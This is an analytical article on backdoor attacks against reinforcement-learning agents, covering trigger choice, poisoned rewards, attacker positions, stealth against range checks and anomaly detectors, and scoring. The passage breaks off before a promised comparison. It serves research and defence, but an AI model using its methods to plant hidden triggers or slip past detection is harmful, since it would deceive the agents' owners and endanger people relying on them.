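# Backdoor triggers and target actions in reinforcement-learning agents

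## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent, and what does the attacker choose?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number that rates the result. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that bring higher numbers. Engineers use this method for robot control, drone navigation and driving. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker with access to the training has added to an agent. The agent does its task normally until its observation meets a condition the attacker chose (the trigger), and then it takes an action the attacker also chose (the target action).

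Most of the research uses small simulated control tasks, of which CartPole is among the simplest. A cart runs on a short track and carries a pole on a hinge. At each time step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle is changing. Together these numbers form the state, and each of them is a state variable. The agent has two actions, a push to the left and a push to the right. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, for at most 500 steps. The rule that turns a state into an action is the policy, here a small neural network that gives a probability for each push. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

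$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. Nobody labels the correct action for each state, so the reward is the only guide to which actions are good. An attacker who can alter rewards can therefore teach the agent behavior its owner never intended.

In *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a backdoored CartPole agent averaged about 498 steps with the backdoor inactive and about 8 once the attacker activated it. A policy that pushes at random lasts longer, about 18 steps, presumably because repeated pushes in one direction topple the pole faster than random pushes, which partly cancel out.

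### The formal definition

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, define a backdoor as a second task that shares the agent's network with the ordinary one. The attacker chooses a set of triggers $\mathcal{T}$ and three functions. The first, $\mathcal{F}_s(s,\delta)$, writes a trigger $\delta$ into a normal state $s$. The second, $\mathcal{F}_a(\delta)$, gives the target action for each trigger. The third, the backdoor reward $\mathcal{R}^{\dagger}$, is a false reward that teaches the agent to connect each trigger with its target action. In CartPole, a trigger might be a position reading at the far left end of the track, with "push right" as its target action. $\mathcal{F}_s$ then replaces the true position with that reading and leaves the other three numbers in the state unchanged.

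Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, write the replacement out for a state with any number of variables. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of variables that the attacker overwrites and $v_j$ the value chosen for variable $j$, then

$$s'_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } j \in \mathcal{I},\\ s_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The same idea applies to agents that take images as input. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) began this line of work with *TrojDRL*, which used a mask to select a small patch of pixels and gave the patch a fixed shade.

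The attacker has two aims. In triggered states, the agent should take the target action with the highest possible probability or, if actions are continuous quantities such as motor torques, come as close to it as possible. In all other states, the agent should behave as if it had no backdoor, which papers define differently. *UNIDOOR* requires the agent's action probabilities to match those of a clean agent, while Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, require its expected return to match. The second requirement is weaker because two agents can both balance the pole for 500 steps with quite different sequences of pushes. An auditor who compares only scores will therefore miss differences that comparing actions could reveal.

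*TrojDRL* adds the condition that the trigger should have little effect on an agent without the backdoor. Otherwise the attacker has merely found a state in which any agent would fail. In CartPole, for example, a clean agent that reads its position as the far left end might push right anyway, to bring the cart back. *UNIDOOR* tests a backdoor with this trigger and action. A high success rate for it would be weaker evidence of an implanted backdoor than the same rate for an action the clean agent avoids.

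### A single action or a whole course of behaviour

The definition above describes an action-level backdoor, which ties a trigger to one action at one time step. A policy-level backdoor switches the agent to a different course of behaviour that may last many steps. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference in *UNIDOOR* with a self-driving car. A policy-level trigger makes the car drive to a hospital instead of a school, by whatever route it finds, while an action-level trigger makes it turn sharply at a moment the attacker picks. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a policy-level backdoor as two policies, a normal one that tries to win and a failing one that takes over when the trigger appears. In a competitive game, the trigger can be a move by the opponent.

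According to *UNIDOOR*, policy-level backdoors require more from the attacker than action-level ones. The attacker must control the training schedule, use a network with some memory of past observations, and retrain the agent to change the goal. With an action-level backdoor, the attacker can pursue a new goal by changing when the trigger appears. *UNIDOOR* itself proposes an action-level attack, and its claims describe the methods published so far more than any limit in principle.

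The boundary between the two is less firm than their names suggest. If the CartPole trigger stays on, a backdoor that controls single pushes makes the agent fail the task completely. *PolicyGuard* accordingly fits TrojDRL's pixel patch into its own scheme of a winning and a failing policy. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses one definition for both, in which the backdoored policy resembles a clean policy on ordinary inputs and a target policy on triggered ones. The levels differ in whether the attacker specifies a single action or a way of behaving.

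### How altered training records create the link

During training, the agent stores its experience as transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken there and the reward that followed. The attacker poisons a small share of these transitions by adding the trigger to the state and setting the reward according to whether the recorded action is the target action. In some of them, the attacker also replaces the action.

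TrojDRL set the pattern in 2019, with a conference version in 2020. Yu and colleagues credit it as the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement-learning agents, meaning agents whose policy is a neural network. Its reward rule is simple: +1 if the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, and −1 if it does anything else. The penalty is there because of how the agents in that study learn. They use one network to choose actions and another to estimate $V(s)$, the return to expect from a state on average. Training then favours actions according to their advantage,

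$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected after taking action $a$. If every action in a triggered state earned a high reward, $V$ would rise along with $Q$ and no action would stand out. The −1 keeps the average low, so that the target action has a clear advantage.

Replacing the recorded action matters most when actions are continuous. A CartPole agent will push right by chance often enough for the attacker to reward it. A walking robot will almost never produce one exact combination of joint torques by chance, so the attacker would have almost nothing to reward without replacing the action. *UNIDOOR* replaces the action in only some of the poisoned transitions, because the agent also needs examples of wrong actions to learn which actions count as the target.

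Kiourti and colleagues tested their scheme on six Atari video games. They altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and the resulting agents took the target action 99 to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, a backdoored agent shown the trigger continuously lost a life after about 24 states on average, compared with 723 for a clean agent shown the same trigger. Without the trigger, the two agents lasted about equally long (660 and 613 states, both with a wide spread).

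These results showed that the attack is possible, but only for one kind of input and a limited set of actions. The study left continuous control to future work, and later researchers found that a fixed reward of plus or minus 1 does not suit every task.

### Who could be in a position to do this

These attacks pose little risk to an owner who trains an agent in-house on code and data that nobody else has touched, but few owners train this way. Training is expensive, and Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, point out that much of the work could go to third parties. *UNIDOOR* describes four attackers, and Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, add the developer of a simulator.

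| Position | What this party can alter | What this party knows or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the finished agent | The entire training process | Knows everything about the agent |
| Insider at the supplier | States and stored transitions | Knows the algorithm, network and training schedule |
| Outsourced trainer | States and stored transitions | Lacks the algorithm, network and schedule, according to *UNIDOOR* |
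| Someone who downloads, alters and re-uploads a shared agent | States, transitions, network and the further training | Lacks the original algorithm and settings |
| Developer of a simulator | The states it returns and how it carries out actions | Cannot see or change rewards |

The entry for the outsourced trainer is odd, since a firm hired to train an agent would normally choose the algorithm. TrojDRL treats the outsourced trainer as its strong attacker, who can change states, actions and rewards. This assumption seems more realistic. Its weak attacker controls only the training environment and cannot change the agent's actions. TrojDRL's attack worked in both cases.

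Attacks also differ in when the tampering happens, a distinction Rathbun and colleagues introduced in *SleeperNets*. In an inner-loop attack, the attacker sits between agent and environment during the interaction and must decide at each step whether to interfere, without knowing how the episode will end. In an outer-loop attack, the attacker waits until the episode is over and then edits the stored records, so the choice of what to change can take the outcome into account. *SleeperNets* describes the two as requiring the same level of access, but *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, written two years later with the same lead author, notes that editing stored records often means placing malicious software on the victim's machine with access to its memory. A simulator developer has no such access and can carry out only inner-loop attacks.

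The simulator attack also shows that a backdoor reward is not necessary. When the agent ignores the target action in a triggered state, the malicious simulator temporarily replaces the agent's actions with random ones. This lowers the agent's true rewards, so it learns to take the target action. Not every attack goes through training data. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a 2025 method that writes a backdoor directly into the parameters of a trained agent.

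After training, all of these parties must still get the trigger to the agent in use. In the examples in *Angel or Demon*, the attacker does this by interfering with a sensor, such as the one that detects whether a lander's left leg has touched the ground. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) starts from the observation that an attacker can often manipulate only part of what a real robot senses.

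### How researchers score an attack

Normal performance is the agent's score on its own task with no trigger present, rescaled so that different tasks are comparable. If $\bar{G}$ is the average total reward per episode, $P_l$ a poor reference score and $P_u$ a good one, then

$$\text{normal performance} = \frac{\bar{G} - P_l}{P_u - P_l},$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For CartPole, *UNIDOOR* takes 0 as the poor score and the official target of 475 as the good one. An agent that averages 380 steps scores 0.80. An agent that averages 500 would score 1.05, which becomes 1. One consequence is that an attack could reduce an agent from 500 steps to 475 without any change in its normal performance as reported.

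The choice of poor score also matters. *Angel or Demon* uses the return of a random policy, which is about −175 in Lunar Lander (a task about landing a small spacecraft). The worst scores in that task are far lower, around −883 for an agent under attack. Using −883 instead would make a mediocre agent look considerably better.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered observations at which the agent takes the target action. For CartPole this is a simple count. Continuous actions almost never match a target exactly, so researchers count an action as a success if its distance from the target is within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

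$$\lVert \pi(\mathcal{F}_s(s,\delta)) - \mathcal{F}_a(\delta) \rVert_2 \le \epsilon .$$

*UNIDOOR* sets $\epsilon$ at 0.05, which is strict. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six driven joints, one target action is a torque of 1 on every joint. An agent that applied 0.95 to each would be about 0.12 away and would count as a failure, even though the robot would move almost the same way. A success rate near 0 in such a task may therefore hide a partial effect. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* measures distance by the largest error on any single joint, which here is only 0.05, so figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

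A success rate also needs a baseline. A clean CartPole agent pushes each way roughly half the time, so a rate of 0.5 could mean there is no backdoor. TrojDRL compared its agents with clean ones for this reason. The formula in *UNIDOOR* doesn't correct for this baseline.

Neither measure is enough alone, and *UNIDOOR* combines them in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2 \times \text{normal performance} \times \text{attack success rate}}{\text{normal performance} + \text{attack success rate}} .$$

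In its Half Cheetah results, one type of backdoor reward gave a normal performance of 0.97 and an attack success rate of 0.00. The combined score is 0 because the attack did not work, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.49 despite the failure. With the reward method that Ma and colleagues propose in *UNIDOOR*, the figures were 0.84 and 0.97, for a combined score of about 0.90.

The published value for the second case is slightly lower, at 0.895, because the study computes a score for each backdoor and then averages the scores. This can give a very different result from applying the formula to the averages. When the same study implanted single backdoors in already trained Bipedal Walker agents, it reported a normal performance of 1.000, an attack success rate of 0.333 and a combined score of 0.333, whereas applying the formula to the two averages would give 0.50. The lower score fits an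 attack that succeeded completely in a third of the cases and failed completely in the others. A reader who saw only the averages might instead think that each agent obeyed its trigger one time in three.

### Three meanings of stealth

Nearly every study in this field calls its attack stealthy, but the word does not always mean the same thing. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that several definitions are possible and define a stealthy attack as one that leaves the agent's normal performance unchanged. An owner who checks the agent's score on its task would not detect such an attack.

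Li and colleagues say the trigger should also be stealthy, altering observations only slightly and being hard for a human to spot. Ashcraft and Karra go further and use triggers made of observations that already occur in normal operation. Here the attacker needs to deceive an operator who watches the sensor readings while the agent runs.

The remaining sense of stealth concerns the training data. In TrojDRL, the attacker must poison as few states as possible and keep the false rewards within the normal range, so that someone monitoring training sees nothing unusual. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* also treats an attack as stealthier when a smaller share of states contains the trigger, and it requires unchanged performance.

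An attack can preserve an agent's normal performance and still be easy to detect. Some of the CartPole triggers in *UNIDOOR* set the cart's velocity far outside the range that occurs in the task. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent performs about as well as a clean one, but a simple range check on velocity would expose the trigger the first time anyone used it. The study's evidence of stealth, which includes near-identical distributions of visited states, comes from agents whose backdoor was inactive, so it doesn't bear on whether a range check would catch the trigger.

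## How does a state become a trigger, and must it lie outside normal operation?

The simplest trigger sets one state variable to a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged, like the false position reading in the earlier CartPole example. The attacker does this in many poisoned transitions whose other three variables vary, so the agent learns to respond to the position reading regardless of the other three.

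The fixed value in this procedure doesn't have to be unusual. A simple range check will catch a reading that never occurs in normal operation. A reading that occurs all the time will pass the check, but it can set off the backdoor when no attacker is present.

### The triggers in *UNIDOOR*

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues list 53 backdoor designs for 11 tasks. The agent has one trigger in 31 designs and two to four in the other 22. Every trigger overwrites a single variable. The list identifies variables only by number, counting from 0, so the physical meanings below assume each task's standard variable order. Angles are in radians.

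| Task | Variable | Trigger value | Target action | Does the value occur in normal operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0: cart position | −4.8 | Push right | No, the episode ends at −2.4 |
| CartPole | 1: cart velocity | 100 | Push right | No, speeds stay below about 10 |
| CartPole | 2: pole angle | −0.42 | Push left | No, the episode ends at about −0.21 |
| CartPole | 3: speed at which the pole turns | −100 | Push left | No, the pole would fall long before |
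| Acrobot | 0: cosine of the first link's angle | 1 | Torque of −1 | Yes, at the start of every episode |
| Acrobot | 2: cosine of the angle between the links | 1 | Torque of 1 | Yes, at the start of every episode |
| Acrobot | 5: speed at which the second link turns | 28.27 | Torque of 1 | Only at the simulator's speed limit |
| Lunar Lander | 0: horizontal position | 1.5 | Do nothing | No, the episode ends at 1 |
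| Lunar Lander | 2: horizontal velocity | −5 | Fire left engine | Very unlikely |
| Lunar Lander | 4: angle of the craft | 3.14 | Fire main engine | Only if the craft is upside down |
| Lunar Lander | 6: contact of the left leg | 0 | Fire right engine | Yes, whenever that leg is off the ground |

All four CartPole triggers lie outside normal operation. The official documentation, Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, allows position readings from −4.8 to 4.8 but ends the episode as soon as the cart goes beyond 2.4 on either side. For the angle of the pole, the Farama Foundation gives a range of about 0.418 either way and ends the episode at half that, which is 12 degrees. The triggers for position and angle therefore sit at the edge of what the format allows, twice as far out as any state in which the agent still has an action to choose. (The caption of the list in *UNIDOOR* gives the position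 trigger as −10, while the list itself gives −4.8. Both are out of reach.)

The documentation sets no limit on the two speeds, but physics does. According to OCaml's *package fehu*, a re-implementation of the task with the same constants, each push has a force of 10, the cart and pole together have a mass of 1.1, and a time step lasts 0.02 seconds. Constant pushing in one direction then accelerates the cart at a little under 10 units per second squared. Even if it started from rest at one end of the permitted track and accelerated all the way to the other, a distance of 4.8, its speed would only reach

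$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 4.8} \approx 9.7 .$$

In practice the pole falls after about ten pushes in the same direction, when the cart's speed is about 2, so the cart cannot reach the trigger value of 100. The pole cannot turn at a speed of 100 either, because it would swing through 2 radians in one time step, nearly ten times the angle that ends the episode.

In Acrobot, by contrast, the task is to swing up a chain of two links that hangs from a fixed point, using a motor at the joint between them. The first two state variables are the cosine and sine of the first link's angle from hanging straight down. The cosine is 1 when the link hangs straight down, which is roughly how every episode begins, and the link passes through this position again on every swing. Because the cosine changes very little near its maximum, it stays above 0.98 whenever the link is within about 11 degrees of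 this position.

Even so, this trigger can produce a state that no real chain could be in. The squares of the cosine and sine of an angle add up to 1. If the first link is horizontal, its true readings are a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. An attacker who changes only the cosine gives the agent the pair (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2. Each value is normal on its own, so a check on each variable separately would miss the impossible pair. When the link is close to hanging straight down, the same change produces a state almost identical to a normal one. Whether a trigger lies outside normal operation can therefore depend on when the attacker uses it.

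In Lunar Lander, three of the four triggers are readings that an agent with any skill at landing would rarely or never produce. The fourth sets variable 6 to 0. Ma and colleagues explain in *Angel or Demon* that this makes the force sensor report that the left leg has not touched the ground. That report is true for most of a flight.

*UNIDOOR* lists at least one more trigger of this kind. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, one trigger is a position of −0.07, with "do not accelerate" as the target action. In the task's standard coordinates, the car starts near −0.5 and the goal is at 0.5, so the car must pass this position every time it succeeds. However, −0.07 is also the lowest velocity the task permits, so Ma and colleagues may have meant velocity rather than position.

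### What happens when the trigger condition arises naturally

If the lander's left leg is in the air and the attacker writes 0 into variable 6, nothing changes, because the reading was already 0. In the notation of the formal definition, $\mathcal{F}_s(s,\delta) = s$ for any state $s$ that already meets the trigger condition, and therefore

$$\pi(\mathcal{F}_s(s,\delta)) = \pi(s).$$

A policy without memory chooses its action based only on the current state, so it must treat a state the same way whether an attacker planted it or it arose naturally.

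This property leads to a rough estimate of what the overlap costs. The estimate is a derivation and not a published result. Suppose the trigger condition holds in a fraction $p$ of the steps of normal operation, and the backdoored agent takes the target action at rate $q$ in those steps. Then about $p \times q$ of all normal steps receive the target action without any attacker being present. The agent would have taken some of these actions anyway. If a clean agent takes the target action at rate $b$ in the same steps, the backdoor adds

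$$p \times (q - b).$$

For a CartPole velocity of 100, $p$ is 0, so the backdoor does not reduce normal performance in this way. For the leg sensor, suppose the left leg is in the air for 90% of the steps, the attack succeeds 90% of the time, and a clean agent fires the right engine in a quarter of its steps. The backdoored agent would then fire the right engine while its left leg is in the air in 81% of all normal steps, about 58 percentage points more than a clean agent would. This would probably make the lander tip over.

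The same reasoning limits the attack success rate. If the attacker writes the trigger into states from normal operation, a fraction $p$ of the triggered observations are ordinary states that the trigger has left unchanged. An agent that behaves like a clean one in those states can reach an attack success rate of at most $pb + (1 - p)$, which is 0.325 with the figures above. To exceed that rate, the agent must also take the target action more often than a clean agent does in normal operation.

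The published results for Lunar Lander do not fit this estimate easily. Ma and colleagues give only averages over the four triggers, with an attack success rate of 0.913 and a normal performance of 0.960. Since neither figure can exceed 1 for any single trigger, the leg trigger must have reached at least 0.65 for attack success and 0.84 for normal performance, even if the other three were perfect. An agent that fired its right engine for two thirds of every flight could hardly land so well. One possible explanation is that the craft spent much of each test standing on the ground, where the false reading differs from the true one and a burst from a side engine does little harm. Results for each trigger would settle this, but *UNIDOOR* doesn't report them.

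A small overlap can matter over a long episode. If the trigger condition holds by chance in one step out of 1,000, independently each time, a 500-step episode has a 39% chance of including at least one such step. Consecutive states tend to be similar in practice, so accidental activations would be fewer but longer. A CartPole agent can usually recover from one wrong push, but a drone that turns sharply next to a wall may crash.

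For continuous readings, $p$ must also include near matches. A position sensor will almost never return exactly −0.07, but neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. So $p$ should be the share of normal steps that come close enough to the trigger to set off the backdoor, which an attacker cannot know without testing the trained agent.

### Triggers made of ordinary observations

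The estimate allows for a trigger that can occur in normal operation but rarely does. Ashcraft and Karra introduced this idea to reinforcement learning in 2021. They call a trigger pattern in-distribution if it lies inside $\Omega$, the set of observations the environment can produce, and simple if it lies outside. By this definition, a CartPole position of −4.8 is a simple trigger, and a leg sensor reading of 0 during flight is an in-distribution one.

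This definition covers whether an observation is possible but not how often it occurs, and the overlap estimate shows why frequency matters. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) adds a condition on frequency, describing in-distribution triggers as conditions that fall within the expected range of the environment but are extremely rare in natural operation.

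An attacker can make a trigger rare by requiring several ordinary conditions at once. Ashcraft and Karra give the example of a Breakout agent that receives the ball's speed, direction and location as numbers. The trigger could be a specific combination of three values that are each ordinary but seldom occur together.

To demonstrate their training method, they first used simple triggers in Atari Boxing. They trained two agents, one with the contents of the game's memory as input and the other with images. Each agent practised in ten copies of the game at once. Eight were normal, and in the other two the trigger was present and the reward had the opposite sign, so the agent gained by losing the fight. Both agents scored an average of 52 in normal games, and with the trigger present their averages fell to −66 and −60.

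Ashcraft and Karra ran the main test of an in-distribution trigger in LavaWorld, a grid where the agent must walk to a green goal square. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and stepping into lava ends the episode in failure. They added a short line of three more lava squares. When this line formed a cross or a T with the main line, the agent earned its reward by walking into the pattern instead of to the goal. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and entered the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the trigger.

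These figures describe a single agent, and each is based on 100 episodes, so the true rates could differ by several percentage points. They are also calculated per episode, while the attack success rate in *UNIDOOR* is calculated per observation. An agent that delays for ten steps and then walks into the lava counts as a full success by the first measure but would score poorly by the second.

Ashcraft and Karra also tried a trigger that arises from the behaviour of several agents. In Pursuit, a team of pursuers has to surround a target that moves at random. They continued training one trained pursuer with a new reward, which was positive when it was one step away from completing the encirclement and negative when it completed it. The pursuer learned to stop just short. This trigger condition arises whenever the team is about to succeed, so it lies fully within normal operation. The study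 reports the pursuer's average reward under the altered rule, around 250, but no score for the original task. It therefore shows that an ordinary situation can serve as a trigger, but not that the agent would still pass a test of its normal performance.

### Four environments and their results

In *Backdoors in DRL* (2025), Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues trained far more agents and compared four environments. One was LavaWorld with a trigger outside normal operation, which multiplied the agent's whole observation by a number or added a number to it. The agent sees a 7 by 7 section of the grid. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, normal observations in this task contain only whole numbers from 0 to 10, so scaling or shifting them can produce values that the grid never generates.

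The other three environments used in-distribution triggers:

- In Randomized LavaWorld, ten lava squares lie in random places. The main trigger is a cross of five adjoining lava squares, and the backdoored agent must walk into one of those five.
- In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in the first room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. The walls have random colours, and a particular sequence of colours makes the agent choose the wrong object.
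- In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a three-wheeled robot car drives to a green circle and avoids a red one while several blocks wander about. If two blocks take up set positions around the car, it heads for the red circle instead.

The trigger in Randomized LavaWorld, a cross, complicated scoring as well as training. An agent sometimes reached the goal without ever seeing the cross, which was the correct behaviour in that case, so Ashcraft and colleagues recorded whether each agent had seen it. Clean agents still scored 23 to 25% on the triggered task, presumably because of such episodes. The selected backdoored agents scored 93%, which is a large difference, though comparing 93% with zero would overstate it.

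In all four environments, the selected agents had success rates of 98 to 100% on the normal task and 93 to 100% on the triggered task. For the two lava environments and Colorful Memory, however, Ashcraft and colleagues included only agents that performed well, and for Colorful Memory they required a success rate of 100%. A separate count of all training runs better indicates how difficult each backdoor was to implant. It shows how many agents reached a success rate of 95%, and for the lava environments it includes additional trigger patterns.

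| Environment | Clean agents, normal task | Backdoored agents, normal task | Backdoored agents, triggered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92.2%) | 419 of 450 (93.1%) | 242 of 450 (53.8%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 622 of 741 (83.9%) | 99 of 741 (13.4%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50.0%) | 310 of 360 (86.1%) | 242 of 360 (67.2%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

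The share of agents that learned the backdoor fell from 53.8% in LavaWorld to 13.4% in Randomized LavaWorld, where the trigger was in-distribution. The drop may not be due to the trigger alone, because the tasks also differed in other ways. In LavaWorld the agent could walk into any lava square, while in Randomized LavaWorld it had to choose one from the cross and avoid the rest. The arrangement of the lava was also more varied in Randomized LavaWorld, and Ashcraft and colleagues began training there with clean episodes on a smaller grid to make learning easier.

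The robot car's trigger was also in-distribution, yet all but one of 240 agents learned it, probably because of how the trigger appears in the network's input. The car measures distances with a laser scanner, and two blocks that stay in fixed positions relative to the car produce nearly constant values in the same few inputs at every step. Ashcraft and colleagues compare the effect to setting those inputs by hand, which is much like overwriting a state variable with a fixed value, as *UNIDOOR* does. A cross of lava, however, can appear anywhere in the agent's view, among lava squares that aren't part of the trigger, so the network has to learn to recognise a shape. On this reading, a trigger is hard to learn when it is hard to tell apart from ordinary input, which is often but not always true of in-distribution triggers. The experiments weren't designed to separate the two explanations, and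 a test with both types of trigger in the same environment would be more informative.

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that implanting a backdoor did not generally harm the normal task. This is true for three of the environments, but in Randomized LavaWorld the share of agents that mastered the normal task fell from 100% to 83.9%. In Colorful Memory that share rose from 50.0% to 86.1%, and the researchers suggest that the extra training needed for the backdoor may also have helped with the normal task.

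If 13.4% of training runs succeed, an attacker would need about seven or eight runs on average to get one working agent. A supplier who controls the whole training process, as *Backdoors in DRL* assumes, can repeat it and deliver only the best result. A low success rate matters more to an attacker who alters the data of a single training run, because they have only one chance.

### Accidental activation

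The trigger in Colorful Memory shows how an attacker can make accidental activation unlikely, and why a calculation on paper is not enough. In the main version, the trigger is one colour pattern on nine wall squares at the end of the corridor. Each square can have any of six colours, so there are $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ possible patterns, and an owner could test the agent for a very long time without meeting the trigger.

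But the backdoored agents often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, particularly when the colours on the wall resembled it. If an agent also reacts to every pattern that differs from the trigger in one or two squares, 946 patterns activate the backdoor instead of one, and the chance of an accidental activation rises from one in 10 million episodes to about one in 10,650.

That is still rare, but Ashcraft and colleagues also used a smaller trigger of three squares, which has 216 possible patterns. An exact match will occur by chance in one episode out of 216. If the agent also reacts when one square has the wrong colour, it reacts in 16 episodes out of 216, or about one in 14. Routine testing would reveal a fault that frequent, even if nobody suspected a backdoor.

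To reduce the confusion, the researchers gave the agents additional training, with the normal reward, in rooms whose colours were similar but not identical to the trigger. This reduced the unwanted behaviour and improved the agents' overall scores. It also makes the attack more work, since half of the normal training environments in this experiment were of this kind.

Simple triggers are mostly easy to distinguish from normal observations. No normal CartPole state comes near a velocity of 100, so an agent can recognize that trigger without learning its exact boundary. An in-distribution trigger is surrounded by ordinary observations, so the agent has to learn where the trigger ends.

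### What the attacker gains in return

The main advantage of an in-distribution trigger is that the attacker does not have to tamper with the agent's sensors or software. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that an attacker using a trigger outside normal operation has to insert it into the sensor's numerical output before that output reaches the network. With an in-distribution trigger, the attacker only has to arrange the surroundings so that a working sensor reports the pattern. In their experiments this meant placing lava squares, colouring walls or steering two blocks.

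An attacker may be able to produce some impossible readings without access to the software, by interfering with a sensor. In one example from *Angel or Demon*, the attacker disturbs the motion sensor of Hopper, a one-legged robot, so that it reports a body angle of 5, which is about 286 degrees if the unit is radians. The paper cites earlier research on such attacks, but its own agents exist only in simulation. Even if the interference works, it would require equipment and precise control over one sensor, neither of which is needed to move an object into view.

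Traffic is a more practical example than lava. *BLAST* (2025) describes earlier work on a backdoored system for controlling traffic congestion, in which the trigger was a particular combination of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. When that combination occurred, the system could slow a vehicle in a way that caused a crash or a traffic jam. An attacker could in principle produce this trigger just by driving, and other drivers could produce it by accident.

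Ashcraft and Karra also hypothesized that in-distribution triggers would be harder to detect, because many detection methods look for anomalies. Neither of the two studies tested this against a detector. The argument is convincing for a detector that examines one observation at a time and checks only whether its values are possible. It is weaker for a detector that also checks how common combinations of values are, since an attacker who wants to avoid accidental activation has to choose a rare combination.

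A check could also look at sequences of observations, which can be unusual even when each observation is ordinary. In Modified Safety Gymnasium the blocks normally wander at random, so two of them may well stand in the trigger positions for a moment. For the attack, Ashcraft and colleagues made the blocks follow the car and keep their positions for the whole episode, which would almost never happen by chance. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the trigger would still count as in-distribution for an agent with memory. The agents in this experiment had no memory, so each saw only one moment at a time.

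## Which state variable and which value make a trigger reliable?

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues fixed each trigger in advance as one variable and one value. In *TooBadRL*, Li and colleagues argue that choosing triggers by rules of thumb makes attacks weaker than they could be, so they calculate the trigger instead. They first let the agent train unpoisoned until its score stops improving, then rank the state variables by their influence on the policy. They take the most influential variable and search for the value that best steers the agent towards the target action, and only then start poisoning.

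### Ranking the variables

The ranking uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the state variables, and the winnings are the change in the policy's output. As an example with invented figures, suppose a CartPole policy uses only the pole's angle and the speed at which the pole turns. When both are at their average values, the policy pushes right with a probability of 0.50. In the state we want to explain, the pole leans right and is turning further right, and the probability is 0.95.

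| Variables set to their actual values | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Angle only | 0.70 |
| Turning speed only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The angle's share of the total rise of 0.45 depends on the order. If we set the angle first, it adds 0.20. If we set it second, it adds 0.35. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.275. The turning speed adds 0.10 or 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0.175, and the two values add up to 0.45. For a set $F$ of any number of variables, the formula averages over every possible order:

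$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $f(S)$ is the policy's output when the variables in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their averages.

The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot with 24 state variables, has 16.8 million subsets for each state. Li and colleagues therefore use an approximation called SHAP, which evaluates a sample of the subsets and fits a simple linear model to the results. They repeat this for many states and average the absolute values to get one influence score per variable.

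Mixing actual and average values can create states that never occur, such as an Acrobot state whose cosine and sine values cannot come from the same angle. The influence score therefore depends partly on how the network responds to inputs that were not in its training data.

To test the ranking, Li and colleagues built triggers from each variable in turn in four tasks: Acrobot, Bipedal Walker, Hopper and Pendulum, where a motor must swing a rod upright and hold it there. Variables with more influence tended to give a higher combined score in all four. A variable picked at random could score below 0.2, particularly in Bipedal Walker and Hopper. (Overwriting several influential variables at once did not raise the combined score.)

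The study gives no correlation coefficient for this link, and its correlation for Pendulum is based on only three points because the task has three state variables. *UNIDOOR* also offers some evidence against a strict rule. Its four Lunar Lander triggers used four different variables, and each trigger must have had an attack success rate of at least 0.65. An attacker can apparently implant triggers in several variables of the same task without ranking the variables first.

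### Searching for a value

Once Li and colleagues have chosen variable $j$, they look for the value that makes the target action $a^{\dagger}$ as likely as possible:

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{v_{\min} \le v \le v_{\max}} \pi\bigl(a^{\dagger} \mid s_{\text{base}}[j \leftarrow v]\bigr).$$

Here $s_{\text{base}}$ is a representative state, such as the average of many normal states, and $[j \leftarrow v]$ means $v$ overwrites variable $j$. For continuous actions, the search minimises the distance between the agent's action and the target action. It usually starts in the middle of the allowed range and moves the value step by step in the direction that reduces this distance.

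Some allowed values, such as the CartPole position of −4.8, do not occur in normal operation. The search may therefore return an in-distribution trigger or one that the task could never produce.

Li and colleagues compared the result with six simpler ways of choosing a value. The combined scores below are averages over five training runs.

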